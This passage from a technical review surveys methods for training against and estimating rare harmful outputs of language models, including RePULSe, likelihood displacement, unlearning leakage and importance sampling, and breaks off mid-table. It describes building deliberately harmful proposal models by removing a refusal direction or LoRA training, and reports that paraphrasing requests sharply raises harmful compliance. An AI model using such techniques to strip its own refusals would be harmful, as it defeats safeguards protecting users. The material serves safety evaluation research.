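The same limit applies to a recent version for language models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model for a range of values of α, so that whoever runs it can choose more caution for medical advice than for creative writing. A small network predicts the cut-off for each prompt and each α, and the model's parameters shift with the chosen value. They tested the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters and report that it performs about as well as training a separate model for each level. However, the method still estimates the worst case from several of the model's own responses to each prompt, and setting α to a very small value doesn't add worse responses to that sample.

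### Searching for bad responses during training

The last column of the first table suggests a different approach, which is to supply a bad response at every update. RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by training a second model to produce them. Its first ingredient is a distribution that favours low rewards:

σ(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · e^(−βr(x)).

The exponential gives bad responses more weight, and β controls how much. The factor p(x | c) favors failures that the target model is relatively likely to produce. In the two-response model, a β of 10 multiplies the odds of the bad response by about 22,000, so a failure with probability one in a million has a probability of about 2% under σ. With a β of 20, its probability is more than 99%.

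Nobody can sample from σ directly, because finding its exact probabilities would mean adding up every possible response. RePULSe therefore trains a proposal, a second language model that can start as a copy of the target model, to imitate σ. Each round of training has the following steps:

1. The proposal writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Importance weights correct for the difference between the proposal and σ.
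3. An update moves the proposal closer to σ.
4. The target model writes its own responses to the same prompts, and the reward model scores these too.
5. A single update to the target model combines both sets of responses.

The combined update follows

E_p[(r(x) − b) · ∇log p(x | c)] − w · E_σ[∇log p(x | c)],

where E_p averages over the target model's responses, E_σ averages over σ, and w sets the balance between them. The first part is ordinary REINFORCE, which maintains the average reward. The second part lowers the probability of the responses that σ favours. Because the probabilities in σ always add up to one, this second part doesn't fade as failures become rarer. In the two-response model, if σ consists almost entirely of the bad response, s falls by about w per update whatever the value of p. With w at 0.1, a thousandfold reduction would take about 70 updates. In the experiments, values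 between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher ones damaged the average reward too much, and lower ones did less to reduce bad responses.

The objective used to train the proposal to imitate σ also matters. A common "mode-seeking" objective mainly penalises the proposal for writing responses that are unlikely under σ, so the proposal can do well by repeating one kind of bad response. Zhao and colleagues used a "mass-covering" objective, which heavily penalises the proposal for giving almost no probability to responses that are likely under σ. This suits a failure like B, which can be worded in many ways. In practice, though, they estimate the objective from the proposal's own responses, so training can't correct for a kind of failure that the proposal never writes.

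### What the experiments found

In the first test, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues counted a completion as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. The completions were short enough that the researchers could add up the probability of every bad one instead of estimating the total from samples.

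REINFORCE and PPO, another standard algorithm, quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress, which is also how a 1/t curve behaves. RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward. The reward did not measure whether the language was sensible, and by the end typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor". When the researchers added a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, the completions became more natural. RePULSe still reached lower probabilities of bad output than REINFORCE with extra punishment for low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus penalty).

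They then trained two chat models on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. SmolLM-135M-Instruct (135 million parameters) wrote up to 20 tokens per response, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion) wrote up to 100. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad responses for both models, though for the smaller one this was true only where bad responses were already relatively rare.

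One comparison isolates the contribution of the proposal by keeping the distribution σ and the two-part update but drawing the candidates for σ from the target model. This version did worse than RePULSe at low rates of bad output. As the target model improves, its samples contain fewer of the responses that σ favours, so the original shortage returns. The weights must also add up to one within each group of samples, so if all the target model's responses to a prompt are acceptable, the second part of the update can only push down acceptable responses, mainly those with the lowest reward.

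B. Zhao and colleagues also measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of responses from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger. They chose those shares to give rewards similar to the cut-offs for bad responses, which suggests failure rates of around one in 10,000 and three in 1,000. They used the same reward model in training and to identify bad responses in the final test, so any failure it missed would be missing from both. The toy test avoided this problem by using a separate list of words.

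RePULSe needs two sets of responses per update, one from each model, which roughly doubles the computing time. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the target model. It still performed better, partly because the models had almost stopped improving by then. With weaker penalties, where ordinary training could still improve the model a lot, RePULSe did much worse than methods that made twice as many updates. The researchers expect RePULSe to overtake those methods with enough computing power, but they didn't have the resources to test this.

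The proposal is a model trained to be harmful, so a capable one would be dangerous if somebody stole it. It searches for bad responses only to the prompts it receives, so it wouldn't find failure C without the triggering prompt. On harmless prompts, its responses tended towards nonsense, which gets a low reward but isn't the kind of failure that makes B dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a well-trained model may give the proposal little to learn from. If the proposal starts as a copy of a model with failure B, it too produces B only about once in ten million responses at first. It could still learn to produce B gradually, because σ rewards every step towards a worse response. The researchers suspect this is why σ worked better than a version with a strict cut-off, which gives no signal until a sample falls below the cut-off. A gradual search needs intermediate responses, each somewhat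 worse than the last and common enough to sample. Without them, the proposal has to find its first example of B by chance, as the target model would.

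## Whether penalising sampled failures also suppresses unsampled ones

The developer may be able to make failure B rarer without an example of it. In a real network, unlike in the two-response model, a training step that lowers the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. If B resembles failures that appear in the sample, training against those could suppress B too.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. For a response of one token, a small training step on prompt c changes the log-probabilities on another prompt c′ by approximately

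Δ log p(· | c′) ≈ −η · S(c′) · K(c′, c) · G(c).

Here η is the step size, G(c) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the scores on prompt c, and S(c′) converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. K(c′, c) measures how much the scores on the two prompts depend on the same parameters. If K is zero, training on c has no effect on c′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this formula to study over-refusal, a side effect of safety training in which a model also refuses harmless requests. The influence that makes an unseen failure rarer can therefore also make good answers rarer.

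In the three-failure example, a single number can stand in for K. Let ρ be the change in B's score for each unit of change in A's. While both failures are rare, training that divides A's probability by F divides B's by about F^ρ. If training makes A a thousand times rarer, the result for B depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Cases of B per day, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
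| 0 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 200 |

This calculation doesn't depend on how rare B is, so B can become less frequent without the developer first waiting a long time to sample it. B stops becoming less frequent when A is too rare to sample. In all five rows, a sample of 100,000 responses would almost certainly contain no case of B, so the developer couldn't tell which row applied.

### Safety training that reaches other categories

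Some recent experiments suggest that ρ is often well above zero. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a version of Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful and trained it further on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. In the "narrow" versions, all 500 safety examples came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the narrow models did significantly better than the original model, even in the filtered categories.

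One proposed explanation for why safety training on one category of failure spreads to others is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training selects one of them. Training on a few hundred refusals to harass people may select a character who also refuses to help build weapons. The safe answers came in four versions, each following a different ethical code. The code that worked best after training on all categories wasn't always the one that spread best from a single category, so good results on the failures in the training data only imperfectly predict results on other failures.

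Harmful behaviour can also spread beyond the examples used in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on narrow sets of incorrect answers. A version with no safety training was affected about as strongly, so earlier safety training gave little protection.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured harmful responses in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts but together accounted for 39% of the test prompts. The method cut the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% in these categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the better-represented ones, a reduction of about three quarters in both cases. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of the training prompts, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. However, all of these categories had some training examples,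 and a failure like B would have none.

Suppression seems to transfer less well between failures of different kinds. *The Missing Half* (2026) examines risky behaviour that arises during a model's training rather than in its answers to users. Teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests barely reduced this behaviour, but training it on 100 harmful answers unexpectedly reduced it.

The successful experiments all concern openly harmful requests, with failure rates high enough for a small test to measure. Del Pinal and colleagues also taught the model good answers instead of penalising its bad ones. These experiments give a developer reason to hope that B will fall along with A, but penalising sampled failures has side effects.

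### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so whatever training takes from one response must go to others. Suppose someone asks a model for help with a crime, and it can give only four answers: "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Yes". The developer considers "Never" too blunt and trains against it. The table gives the result of one large training step under two different assumptions about the model:

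| Answer | Before | Each answer has its own score | All answers share one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 88% | 57% |
| Never | 20% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Maybe | 6% | 4.0% | 13% |
| Yes | 4% | 2.6% | 24% |

"Never" falls by about the same amount in both cases, but the dangerous answer, "Yes", becomes rarer in one case and six times as common in the other.

With separate scores, a step of size 1 against "Never" lowers its score by 0.8, which is one minus its probability. Every other answer's score rises by that answer's own probability, so the score for "No" rises by 0.70 and the score for "Yes" by only 0.04. As a result, "No" gains all the probability that "Never" loses, plus some from "Maybe" and "Yes". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If the other answers had shared the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, "Yes" would have risen to 4.7%.

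Squeezing therefore helps when the most likely answer is safe. If "Yes" had started at 70% and "No" at 4%, the same step would have raised "Yes" to 88%. Once a model has begun a harmful answer, the most likely next words may be harmful too, so penalising one harmful continuation could strengthen another.

The effect is worse when the penalised response was already improbable, as Ren explains in a later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). Self-sampled negatives have an advantage because a response the model has just written is usually not very improbable. Ren gives this as a reason why DPO, the preference method from the first section, often works better on fresh samples than on a fixed dataset. A developer who got an example of B some other way and trained against it would lose this advantage.

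In the thesis's experiments with a fixed dataset, long DPO training made nearly every response the researchers tracked less likely, including the preferred responses and random strings of words. Probability shifted to the sequence formed by choosing the most likely token at each step, and some models began thanking the user over and over.

Later work has refined this account. When training raises one response and lowers another on the same prompt, the squeezing cancels out in a single step on a single token. It returns in longer responses because the tokens after the first difference no longer share a context. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes the squeezing to DPO not sufficiently reducing the influence of "easy negatives", responses that the model already ranks far below the preferred one. This suggests that the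 problem can be fixed without abandoning preference training.

Ren's remedy is to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses first, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT judged this model's answers more helpful than the baseline's in 69% of comparisons. Ren warns that the method is risky if the rejected responses contain sensitive or inappropriate material. For a failure like B, the first stage would teach the model the output that DPO is supposed to remove.

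Leaving out the preferred responses altogether is worse. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) warn that simply minimising the probability of bad responses makes a model useless. They used human-labelled bad responses, but added the model's own samples as examples to keep.

### When penalising a refusal produces compliance

The last column of the table assumes that the four answers lie on one scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1, "Maybe" at 0 and "Yes" at +1. The model has a single internal number, and each answer's score is its position on the scale multiplied by that number. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the number, because "No" is higher on the scale. Raising it by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. As intended, "No" becomes 9.5 times as likely as "Never", up from 3.5 times, but both become less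 likely and "Yes" gains more than any other answer.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three language models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers. They found that training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

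They then tested the usual way of using a model's own samples for safety training. Two chat models each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to increase refusals. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

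For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly penalised one refusal in favour of another, as in the four-word example. This is especially likely when failures are rare. If failure A occurs once in 1,000 responses, only about one pair in 500 contains both a failure and an acceptable response, and nearly all the others contain two acceptable ones. As a model improves, more of its self-sampled "negatives" are therefore harmless responses that happened to score lower.

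Razin and colleagues found a way to identify the pairs responsible. As a model processes a response, it produces a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, at each token. If H⁺ is the sum of these vectors for the preferred response and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one, their score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Across sets of training pairs, a higher score always went with a larger fall in the probability of the preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores no longer reduced refusals. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

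Reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem. Ren's thesis examines GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. An incorrect attempt at a mathematics problem often contains correct steps, and penalising it can hold down the probability of correct attempts that share those steps. On most of 40 test problems, a single update that ignored the incorrect attempts raised the probability of the correct ones more than ordinary GRPO did. Ren nevertheless advises against discarding incorrect attempts, because they help the model generalise, and proposes reducing the influence of only those tokens that hold down the correct attempts.

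### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Research on unlearning tests suppression more directly. Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular information from a model, such as private facts or the contents of a book, while leaving its other abilities intact. Researchers know exactly what the model should no longer produce, so they can sample it repeatedly and check whether the same information appears in other wordings.

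Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but when sampled it sometimes gave the correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. They also drew 1,024 answers to a question from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and found that unlearning methods with identical scores under greedy decoding had very different distributions of answers.

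Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of samples. They used TOFU with a small Llama model and drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1. From these they estimated the share of questions for which at least one of k answers would reveal the information:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
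| Retrained without the information | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a common unlearning method that penalises the answers to be forgotten. Scholten and colleagues proposed adding an entropy penalty to make leaks less likely by making the model's answers to the relevant questions less varied. The penalty reduced leakage in their tests but not in this one.

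The retrained model had never seen the information, yet it "leaked" on 62.2% of questions within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses and a lenient judge presumably account for those cases, and for many of the NPO model's too. The gap between the two models, about 12 percentage points at 128 attempts, is therefore the fairer measure of what NPO left behind. A low score can also be misleading. On a different benchmark, about hazardous biology, the NPO model leaked nothing in free-form answers because it wrote gibberish.

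Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the leaks to models generating text one token at a time. Unlearning can make the first sensitive token improbable without changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow it. If sampling produces that first token, the model is very likely to produce the rest. Leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant when the decoder sampled from only the most probable tokens, and rose when it sampled from all of them.

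The results for RULE, the paper's own method, are the best evidence here for penalising a model's own sampled failures. Most unlearning methods penalise a fixed list of answers, which may leave paraphrases untouched. In each round of training, RULE samples several answers to every question, adds the leaking answers to the list and trains again. The resulting model leaked far less than the retrained model, and it scored slightly higher than before unlearning on questions it was supposed to remember.

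The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers knew which questions to ask and had a correct answer to compare each response with. Leaks were also common at the start, so there were plenty to collect in the first rounds. Even so, the finished model's leak rate still grew by 40 to 50% with each doubling of the number of answers beyond 32. With 200 answers per question, the test provides almost no evidence about leaks as rare as B.

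### Which failures fall together

RULE's success suggests that varied negatives matter more than many copies of one. The value of ρ may differ between the many wordings of failure B. Suppose half of B's probability lies in wordings with a ρ of 1 and the other half in wordings with a ρ of 0. Making A a thousand times rarer would cut B from 100 cases a day to about 50, and making A a million times rarer would still leave about 50. Nearly all the remaining cases would use the wordings least related to anything in the sample, so the developer would gain more from one new kind of negative than from thousands more examples of A.

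Textual similarity is a poor guide to which wordings those are, as the failure of edit counts in Razin and colleagues' experiments indicates. Two answers about different crimes may depend on the same internal feature, such as a general willingness to help with harmful requests, and training against one would then make the other less likely. Two nearly identical refusals may differ mainly in a feature that leads towards compliance. Penalising A will probably help suppress B if B comes from that general willingness. But if B is an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dose in otherwise sensible medical advice, training against rude or openly harmful answers may not affect it.

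Failure C is harder to suppress in this way, even if it shares a feature with A. On its one prompt, the model fails about 99 times for every acceptable response. With a ρ of 0.5, the training that makes A a thousand times rarer and B about 32 times rarer also divides these odds by 32, to about three to one, so the model would still fail on that prompt about three times out of four. If the prompt triggers the failure through a feature that is never active in ordinary conversations, ρ is zero and C does not change.

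## Importance sampling from a less safe version of the model

Even if training on other failures makes failure B rarer, measuring its new rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take more than a billion responses. Importance sampling can take far fewer. The developer draws responses from a proposal, a second distribution in which bad responses are more common, and then corrects for the difference between the two distributions. RePULSe used a similar correction during training, but here the developer only measures the target model and doesn't change it.

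### The estimator and its variance

The query risk on a prompt c is the sum of p(x | c) over all bad responses x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x | c), the probability of the same response under the proposal, leaves the sum unchanged:

Q(c) = Σ p(x | c) · h(x; c) = Σ q(x | c) · [p(x | c) / q(x | c)] · h(x; c).

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the proposal. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w. The developer can therefore draw N responses from the proposal and calculate

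Q̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ; c).

A bad response that is 100,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target model has a weight of 1/100,000, meaning it counts as that fraction of a failure. The developer can compute the weight exactly by running both models on the response, dividing the target's probability for each token by the proposal's, and multiplying the ratios. If the developer draws a fresh prompt from ordinary traffic for every response, the same formula estimates population risk.

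If the proposal can produce every bad response that the target model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Otherwise, it leaves out some failures however large the sample. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts. If Q is the true query risk and r is the share of the proposal's responses that are bad, then

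Var(Q̂) / Q² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The term (1 − r)/r is large when the proposal seldom produces a bad response. The term χ²/r reflects how uneven the weights are, where χ² is the variance of the weights among bad responses after dividing each weight by their average. If all bad responses have the same weight, χ² is zero. The square root of the whole expression is the relative error. In plain sampling, the proposal is the target model itself, so r equals Q, every weight is 1, and the relative error is about 1/√(NQ), as before.

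The ideal proposal would produce only bad responses, in the same proportions as the target model does. Both terms would then be zero, and every response's weight would equal Q, so a single response would be enough. But calculating that proposal's probabilities requires already knowing Q.

A proposal can be far from ideal and still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the target model fails on a prompt once in a million responses, the proposal fails on it 10% of the time, and all bad responses have the same weight, 1/100,000. A sample of 1,000 responses from the proposal contains about 100 bad ones, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a relative error of 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million responses for the same precision.

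Uneven weights reduce this advantage. If the standard deviation of the weights among bad responses were three times their average, χ² would be 9, and the relative error would rise to 31%. Bringing it back down to 9.5% would take 11,000 responses. Long responses tend to have uneven weights because small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply. If the target model is 10% more likely than the proposal to choose each of 100 tokens, the response's weight is almost 14,000.

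### A stable estimate that is half the truth

Now suppose the proposal rarely produces some wordings of the failure. When the target model fails, it gives numbered instructions half the time and tells the same instructions as a story the other half. The proposal gives the numbered instructions in 10% of its responses, but the story only once in a billion responses.

The developer again draws 1,000 responses and finds about 100 failures, all of them numbered instructions, each with a weight of 1/200,000. The estimate is one in two million, half the true rate. Its relative error, calculated from the sample, is still 9.5%, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.6 in a million and exclude the true rate. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help, because even in 1,000 repetitions there is a 99.9% chance that the story version would never appear.

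The estimator is still unbiased, because rare, extreme overestimates balance the usual underestimates. About once in a million repetitions, a story does appear. Its weight is 500, so the estimate jumps to about 0.5, half a million times the true rate. Including these overestimates, the true relative error is about 50,000%, compared with about 3,200% for 1,000 plain samples. The proposal makes the estimate worse than plain sampling, though nearly every run looks precise.

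Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, and it usually makes a model look safer than it is. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes methods that transform the weights to make estimates less variable, but these methods can make the underestimate permanent. If the developer capped every weight at 1, a story would no longer cause a huge overestimate, but even an unlimited sample would give half the true rate.

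### What effective sample size measures

The usual check on an importance sample is its effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals N, the number of samples, if all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. People often read it as the number of plain samples that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the derivation of the formula and found that it depends on several unrealistic assumptions. The result always lies between 1 and N, whatever the true precision. The formula also doesn't account for which event the developer wants to measure or how varied the sampled responses are. After resampling, a common step that makes all the weights equal, the result would be N even if the sample consisted of N copies of one response.

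In the example, assume that the proposal produces acceptable responses in the same proportions as the target model. Each of these has a weight of about 1.1, and the two cases compare as follows:

| Typical sample of 1,000 responses | Proposal covers all wordings | Proposal almost never tells stories |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, all responses | 900 | 900 |
| Effective sample size, bad responses only | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
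| Estimated failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million |
| Plain samples that would be equally precise | 110 million | 4 |

The effective sample size is the same in both columns because the stories aren't in the sample. A higher value means only that the weights in the sample are more even. Other measures have the same limitation. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes several, including one that uses only the largest weight, and points out that such measures ignore how similar the samples are to each other.

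The estimated variance isn't a reliable check either. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably be below it at some sample size, however poor the proposal. That sample size can be astronomically large, but the paper also found the problem in a simple simulation. It sampled 100 tosses of a fair coin and used weights to represent a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, estimating a quantity whose true value was exactly 1. For samples of up to a million, the estimated error stayed fairly small and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

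Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking what share of the total weight belongs to the largest weight, but they also give a case where this fails. If the proposal chooses evenly among a billion outputs, while the target distribution puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that output. All the weights in the sample will then be equal, so the largest will make up only 0.1% of the total.

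In that case, averaging the weights of all responses, good and bad, would reveal the problem, because the average should be 1 but would be 0.5. The check doesn't work when the failure is rare. The missing stories then make up only one two-millionth of the target model's probability, which is too little to detect when the average weight of 1,000 responses varies by about 1% by chance.

An example of the failure from another source, such as a red-teamer, would be a better test. The developer could calculate its weight without sampling it, and an enormous weight would reveal under-coverage. But this checks only wordings that somebody has already found.

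### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues built their proposals with activation steering, which changes the model's hidden vectors (its activations) while it generates text, without further training.

To make the models less likely to refuse, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction, r, associated with refusal. They repeated this for different layers and token positions and used separate requests to choose the best direction. While the model writes, the method removes part of the activations that lies along it:

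a′ = a − λ(r · a)r,

where a is the list of activations, r has length 1 and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the whole component disappears. A smaller value often works better, because stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also takes the proposal further from the target model.

They made two further adjustments to keep the proposal close to the target model. One was to average the steered model's and the target model's probabilities at every token, giving the target a share α. This ensures that the proposal can produce anything the target model can, and it limits the ratio for each token to 1/α. But a response's weight is the product of its token ratios, so with α at 0.1, a response of 100 tokens could in principle have a weight of 10^100. If the developer instead drew a tenth of the complete responses from the target model and calculated all weights from the combined distribution,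 no weight could exceed 10. That would prevent extreme overestimates, but a sample of 1,000 would still be hardly more likely to include the missing stories than 100 plain samples.

The other adjustment is to switch models partway through an answer. The steered model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest, so only those first tokens affect the weight. This should work well if the target model would continue a harmful answer once it had been started. It is less suited to failures that appear late in an otherwise ordinary response.

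To choose the steering strength, mixing share and switching point, Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. They drew k responses from proposals with randomly chosen settings, then looked for the setting φ that minimises

−(1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ; c) · log q_φ(xᵢ | c).

This favours settings that make the observed harmful responses likely, especially those with large weights. Harmless responses add nothing to the sum, because h is zero for them. A harmful wording that none of the random settings produced can't affect the choice either, so the method may select a proposal that gives it too little probability. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal for each target model and applied it to all the requests.

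They tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. Estimates from 1,000 proposal responses per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. For every model they compared, the selected proposal also had a smaller error than proposals with fixed steering strengths.

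They also measured sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts) in two models, using 20 leading questions for each trait. For these, they added a steering direction associated with the trait instead of removing one associated with refusal. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

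These comparisons are weakest for the rarest failures. At a risk of one in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful response on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found nothing. They had no reference value for much lower estimates, such as Phi-4's 5 in a trillion. Such an estimate could be far too low if the steered model rarely produced the wordings Phi-4 would use when it failed.

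Yang and colleagues object that the method needs examples of the failure, both to find a steering direction and to choose the settings. The refusal direction avoids part of this problem because it comes mainly from harmful requests, which are easy to write. But choosing the settings still requires harmful responses, and for failures other than ordinary compliance, the right steering direction may be unclear.

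### The same request in other words

Because they could estimate a query's risk with less compute, Angell and colleagues could compare many versions of the same request. They had xAI's Grok-3 model write 25 paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused for four requests, which left 309. The paraphrases generally meant the same as the originals and weren't designed to get around safety training.

Changing the words often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Two of the requests, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and the other about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had these estimated risks:

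| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

For Phi-4, the largest change is a factor of 300 million, which comes from rewording a request for how to make someone "feel inferior" as a request for ways to "belittle" them. Qwen's estimate of zero only means that the proposal produced no harmful response to the original wording.

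Taking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, because some will be too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked the result with plain sampling, drawing 100 responses to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when each was replaced by its paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

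The query risk for one wording, however precisely it is estimated, can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when many people ask the same question in different words. If users were equally likely to use the original gender question or any of its 25 paraphrases, Phi-4's average risk would be at least 6 in 100,000, more than ten million times its risk on the original.

The method also needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website. The judge's mistakes remain a problem too. In the example with a failure rate of one in a million, an acceptable response has a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flagged one such response in a sample of 1,000, the estimate would rise to about one in 900.

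Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They describe how to extend the estimator to reasoning models and to longer conversations, where a simulated user would supply the replies. But each extra reasoning step or conversation turn adds more ratios to the weight, which makes uneven weights more likely.

### Changing the model's parameters

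Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, creates the proposal by training a copy of the target model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This allows more complicated changes than steering, and the method can start without examples of the failure.

The failure is too rare at first to train on directly, so Yang and colleagues use a surrogate, a score that varies smoothly with the model's parameters and should rise as the failure becomes more likely. If the failure is the appearance of a particular token, the surrogate is that token's log-probability, averaged over every position in the response. Training can increase this score even in responses where the token never appears.

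Each training round draws responses from the current proposal and changes its parameters to increase the average of

S(x) − λR(x),

where S is the surrogate and R is a penalty for moving away from the target model. To calculate R, the method compares the two models' full sets of next-token probabilities at every position in the response. The penalty discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few easy wordings.

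The chosen penalty is easier to measure than χ², the unevenness in the variance formula, because it depends mainly on responses that the proposal produces often. Penalising χ² would seem more natural, but the largest contributions to χ² come from bad responses that the proposal hardly ever produces, so a training sample can make it look small when it is huge. The chosen penalty can't, however, restore wordings that the surrogate has led the proposal to neglect.

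During training, the method raises the strength of the penalty, λ, when the effective sample size is below a chosen share of the sample and lowers it when it is above. The failure stays rare if λ is too high, but if λ is too low, the proposal collapses onto a few wordings and the estimate is much too small. Once at least 10% of responses are failures, the method calculates the effective sample size from the failures alone and aims for a tenth of their number. This target corresponds to a χ² of 9, as in the earlier example of uneven weights. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size only as rough feedback, and warn that it can stay high when the proposal misses entire groups of failures.

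Training stops after 300 rounds with 128 responses each. The method then draws new responses from the finished proposal and calculates their exact importance weights. The surrogate isn't part of this final estimate, so a poor surrogate doesn't bias it in theory, but it can lead to under-coverage.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For 246 of the events, a single specified token had to appear in a short continuation. One of the rarest was "RandomRedditor" appearing among the ten tokens GPT-2 wrote after "Once upon a time". The other 73 events required several particular words, or a score above a threshold on a simple profanity classifier.

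For single tokens with probabilities below one in ten million, the average gain over plain sampling was more than 800-fold, including the cost of training the proposal. The table gives results for GPT-2, where the standard was that 95% of estimates should be within a factor of ten of the true probability:

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Proposal samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
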